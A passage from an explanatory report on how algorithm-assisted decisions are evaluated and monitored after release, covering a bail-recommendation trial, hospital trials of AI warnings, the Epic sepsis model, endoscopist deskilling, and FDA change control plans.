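A person arrested in Dane County, Wisconsin, soon appears before a judge, who decides whether to release them on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested a tool that scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommends one of the two options. Court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation only when the case number was even.

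In 1,891 cases, the recommendation made almost no difference to the total. The judge required cash bail in 25.6% of cases with it and 25.2% without it. It would be natural to conclude that the judge ignored it, but Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published counts from the same trial that show otherwise:

| The tool recommended | Judge required cash bail, without seeing the recommendation | After seeing it |
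|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Release on a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The judge's decisions moved towards the tool's recommendations in both kinds of case, but the two changes cancelled out in the overall rate of cash bail. A deployer that monitored only that rate would have missed the tool's influence.

To see whether the decisions became more accurate, researchers have to deal with a gap in the records. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misses court, and requiring bail from someone who would have returned anyway. Nobody can observe the second mistake, because the person did not receive the simple release. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment gets round this. Let *A* be the unknown share of all arrested people who would return to court if released on a signature. Then

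second mistake = *A* − (share released who did return)

Chance makes *A* about the same in both groups, so it drops out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. With the counts that Imai and colleagues published for missed court dates, the two error rates are

without the tool: 218/943 + *A* − 487/943 = *A* − 28.5 percentage points

with the tool: 221/948 + *A* − 484/948 = *A* − 27.7 percentage points

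The error rate was therefore 0.8 percentage points higher with the tool, but this simple calculation has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in a fuller analysis. The tool may still have modestly raised or lowered the error rate.

They also estimated that the tool would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. In this court, following the aid more closely would probably have made decisions worse. This trial is a good reason not to assume that operators should follow their aids more closely, as the dispatch and clinic studies suggest.

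Imai and colleagues also found what they describe as suggestive evidence that the recommendations made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom the tool rated as risky. Neither the average effect nor a test of the tool's accuracy would reveal this.

### Trials in which fewer patients died

Hospital trials give better evidence that aids can help patients. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total, five of AI and five of other computerised decision support. Eight trials found an improvement in at least one part of the care process, such as earlier recognition of a deteriorating patient or closer adherence to a protocol. Two reported fewer deaths, one with a model that predicts sepsis and the other with an early-warning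 system.

Two of the ten trials found a significant reduction in deaths, which would be unlikely by chance alone. If none of the aids affected deaths and each trial had a 2.5% chance of a falsely significant reduction, the chance of two or more such results would be about 2.5%. This assumes that each trial tested deaths once and that disappointing trials were as likely to be published as successful ones. Some of the other eight trials may have been too small to detect a difference in deaths, so their results do not show that those aids had no effect. Munoz and colleagues found that many reports did not give enough detail about the software version or how staff interacted with it, which makes it difficult to learn why the two successes differed from the rest.

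*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes another successful trial, in which the mechanism is clearer. It involved 15,965 hospital patients and 39 physicians. Software analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For a random half of the patients, it warned the physician if the risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The reduction occurred mainly among patients the software had classified as high-risk, the only ones for whom it could issue a warning.

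This aid had several advantages over the one in Copenhagen. It probably gave physicians new information, since a recording can contain signs of danger that a person would not notice. Physicians also had hours or days to respond, and could order more tests or watch the patient more closely. Deaths were more common than in the Kenyan clinics, so a trial of this size could detect the change.

The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the software's accuracy. A warning draws attention to a patient, and extra attention might help some patients even if a hospital chose them at random. Comparing the software with a simple rule based on age and vital signs would show whether the more complex analysis was worth paying for.

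### Where the gain disappeared

Few of these studies tracked advice from its appearance on screen to the final outcome, and the point at which the benefit could no longer be traced varied between them. Their designs also rule out different explanations for the results.

| Study | Where the benefit stopped or shrank | What the design largely rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan trial | Clinicians followed much of the advice only in part, and few patients did badly in either group | A very large benefit; patients reacting to knowledge of the aid | A modest benefit, or a larger one with fuller use |
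| Nigerian study | Many suggestions were unhelpful, and workers did not filter them well | Differences between patients, since each had a plan before and after advice | What workers would do if their plans counted |
| Copenhagen trial | Dispatchers already recognised most of the flagged arrests and were no faster with alerts | Poor detection on live calls | False alarms, display, training, or learning from earlier alerts |
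| Child-welfare study | Workers corrected some faulty scores and accepted others | The objection that people behave this way only in a laboratory | Whether the score or another change altered decisions |
| Bail trial | The judge's decisions moved towards the tool without becoming clearly more accurate | A judge who ignored the tool | Small gains or losses, and the reactions of other judges |

A deployer could easily draw the wrong lesson from any one of these trials. Before urging staff to follow an aid more often, it needs to know whether the staff or the aid is right when they disagree. After the Kenyan trial, a deployer might press staff to resolve more red warnings, which could help if most warnings are as sound as the panel thought. In the Dane County court, the same pressure would probably have sent more people to jail because they couldn't pay bail, without making anyone safer.

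Better data collection would settle some of these questions without a larger trial. Researchers can run the software silently for the comparison group, as Penda did in its first study and Blomberg and colleagues did in Copenhagen, and add a review by someone who has seen the patient. Neither step makes up for too few patients when the outcome is rare, which is why the Kenyan trial could improve clinicians' notes without answering its main question.

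Trial results also go out of date. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o as it stood in 2025 and describe their result as a benchmark for that time. A clinic that installed AI Consult with a newer model would probably get better advice, but it could not assume that its staff would follow the right parts of that advice.

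## Checking the aid and its users after release

A live trial tests one version of an aid with one group of operators for a few months, but the deployer may then use the aid for years as conditions change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patient populations, treatments and ways of recording data change. Developers also update the software, and operators who have used an aid for two years may check it less carefully than they did during the trial.

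### What to track

A dispatch service can monitor its aid at each step from the incoming call to the patient's outcome.

| What to track | Example | What a change might mean | When the service knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of calls the software managed to analyse | An overloaded server or a new telephone system | Same day |
| Outputs | Share of calls flagged | A software fault, or a different mix of callers | Same day |
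| Overrides | Share of alerts dismissed, and how quickly | Worse alerts, or less careful staff | Within weeks |
| Outcomes | Arrests flagged and missed, also by language and age | A less accurate aid | After months |

Changes in an aid's inputs and outputs give early but indirect evidence about its accuracy. A flu epidemic changes what callers describe without necessarily making the aid less accurate. Changes in how often dispatchers override the aid are also ambiguous. If they dismissed 60% of alerts last year and 40% this year, the alerts may have improved or the dispatchers may have stopped questioning them. The service has to review a sample of accepted alerts to find out which.

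Outcomes are the best evidence of how well an aid works, but they arrive late. For a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well it predicts survival to day 5, to detect problems earlier.

Deployers have little tested advice on monitoring. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 publications that described specific monitoring methods. Two thirds were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations, and only nine reported testing or using the methods in clinical practice. The one official guideline it found assumed that hospitals could easily learn the true outcomes.

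### Setting the alarm

Monitoring needs a rule for when a bad month calls for action. Control charts, which come from manufacturing, set limits around the variation that chance alone would produce. With about 69 confirmed arrests a month and a sensitivity of 85%, the Copenhagen aid would miss about ten arrests in an average month, but sometimes six or fifteen. If its sensitivity fell to 75%, it would miss about 17 in an average month.

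| Alarm when the aid misses | False alarms while sensitivity is still 85% | Average time to an alarm after a fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or more arrests in a month | One in about 3½ years | 1.7 months |
| 20 or more arrests in a month | One in about 38 years | 3.8 months |

A limit of 17 misses is clearly better here than a limit of 20. After the fall, the aid misses about seven more arrests each month, and waiting for 20 misses would leave about 14 more arrests without an alert. False alarms under the lower limit would lead only to an unnecessary investigation every few years.

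The choice is harder when a service watches many measures. A common limit of three standard deviations gives about one false alarm a year for each measure checked daily. With 30 independent measures, that becomes one every 12 days, and the people who monitor the aid may start to ignore their own alerts.

Someone also has to act on an alarm. A named analyst could investigate when a measure crosses its limit, and any shift manager could suspend the aid immediately if it has an obvious fault. A suspended aid can keep running with its output hidden, so engineers can find the fault and check the repair on live calls.

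### When a useful warning looks wrong

Outcome records can mislead. For example, a hospital aid might warn nurses that 100 of every 1,000 patients are likely to deteriorate. Of those 100, 40 would deteriorate without extra care.

| Per 1,000 patients | Nobody acts on the warnings | Nurses act and prevent 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 100 |
| Deteriorations after a warning | 40 | 10 |
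| Deteriorations without a warning | 10 | 10 |
| Warnings that look right | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The model is the same in both columns, but it looks worse when the nurses respond better. A manager who saw only the records might therefore switch off an aid that spares 30 patients in every 1,000. Cases where the aid gives no warning are easier to judge, because 890 of those 900 patients stay well in either column.

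Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the apparent sensitivity was about 40% below its true value, and the apparent share of warnings that were correct was about 65% below its true value.

The most direct remedy is to withhold the warning for a random share of patients and see what happens to them. To estimate the 40% figure to within 10 percentage points, the hospital would need to withhold about 92 warnings. If 30 in every 100 warnings prevent a deterioration, about 28 patients would deteriorate because their warning was withheld. A hospital could hardly justify this for an aid it knows works. It is much easier to justify when nobody knows whether the warnings help, as in Copenhagen before the trial. Withholding only warnings just above the threshold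 would probably do less harm, but the hospital would learn little about high-risk patients.

Ansari and colleagues consider other remedies. A hospital could watch overall outcomes instead, but these may stay the same because staff ignore an accurate aid, or improve because of the season. Developers could add treatment to the model as an input, but sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may associate treatment with danger and overestimate risk even more.

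The method that Ansari and colleagues propose estimates how many events the warnings prevented and adds them back. It derives that number from how many more patients received treatment after the aid's release and how well the treatment works. In the example, the corrected share of right warnings is

10/100 + 30/100 = 40%

This harms nobody, but it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If nurses choose whom to treat for reasons that are not in the records, the estimate may be wrong, and the hospital cannot test for that. Ansari and colleagues have shown only in simulations that the correction works, and only for aids that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient.

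Retraining the model on the hospital's new records could make matters worse. Most of the flagged patients in those records stayed well, so the new model might learn that their symptoms are harmless and stop warning about them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that predict patients' outcomes under a specified treatment. Such models avoid this mistake if the developer has suitable data.

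### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's own studies at three sites found an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The meta-analysis later pooled three external studies and found an AUROC of 0.65.

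Part of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis, so it doesn't prove that the model got worse after its release. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who accepted Epic's analysis but considered its definition, based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful in care. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, and so may learn nothing new from the resulting warning. Hospitals could have found both problems by testing the model on their own patients before switching it on.

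Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which broadly agrees with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. This was an improvement on the old version, which ran in the background on the same patients and scored 0.65 to 0.84.

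Most alerts would still be false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. In Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

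Testing the model after its release may also have made it look better than it is, the opposite of the error in the nurses' example. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

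In August 2025, four years after the critical evaluation, more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. The evaluation could not protect patients in hospitals where nobody was responsible for acting on it.

### Operators who lose practice

Operators can change even if the software does not. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. From late 2021, an AI marked suspected growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it.

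| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it. They also point out that this could distort trial results. Comparing only the last two rows would suggest that AI raised detection by 2.9 points, although both figures are below the original 28.4%.

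But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long they took. The later group included more men, which should have raised detection, but its patients were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in detection, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

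Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but they showed no clear lasting gain or loss.

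Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of attention might disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), and the lower end of that interval would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

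A deployer can check its own staff by having them handle some cases without the aid and comparing their results over time. This also keeps them in practice for when someone has to suspend the aid. Randomly withholding advice in some cases could serve both purposes, but it raises the same ethical problem as before. Simulated cases avoid that problem but are less realistic.

### Replacing the model

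By the time the results of the Kenyan trial appeared in 2026, models newer than GPT-4o were in use. Some of the evidence still applies to them, such as how rare treatment failure was and how often clinicians followed only part of the advice. But the estimated effect on patients is specific to GPT-4o with that display and those clinicians. A newer model might raise more alerts, or make mistakes that are rarer but harder for clinicians to spot.

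A deployer can narrow this uncertainty without repeating the whole trial by running stored cases through both models and having experts review those where the advice differs. Suppose the advice differs in 800 of 10,000 cases, and the new model is better in 600 and worse in 200. The upgrade is an improvement overall, but it brings 200 errors that the old model did not make, and staff have had no chance to learn when to expect them. If the errors include missed emergencies, the deployer should hold back the upgrade.

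The next step is to run the new model silently on live cases and then let a few operators use it. Once the new model is in general use, the old one can keep running in the background, as Epic's did, so that the deployer can see whether a change in results comes from the new model or from a different mix of patients. A large change in the type of advice, such as a move from warnings to complete treatment plans, would justify a new randomised trial, because staff would be doing a different task.

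### Approving changes in advance

A full review of every update would delay improvements, but if only the first version were reviewed, an untested product could end up on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each.

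For a sepsis model, a plan might allow yearly retraining on recent records. It could require the new version to catch at least as many cases as the old one in a fresh test, without more false alarms or worse results for any age group. If the new version failed, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer might need a new application to extend the model from adults to newborn babies if the plan did not cover that change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still require a new application.

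It is less clear how this would work for a language model that can comment on almost any illness, since no fixed test covers everything it might write. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's proposed framework, which it says considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely.

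Whatever the FDA decides, a plan that tests only the software's accuracy would not show whether clinicians can still recognise its mistakes after an update. Manufacturers could add a short exercise in which clinicians use the new version on simulated cases with planted errors before it reaches patients.
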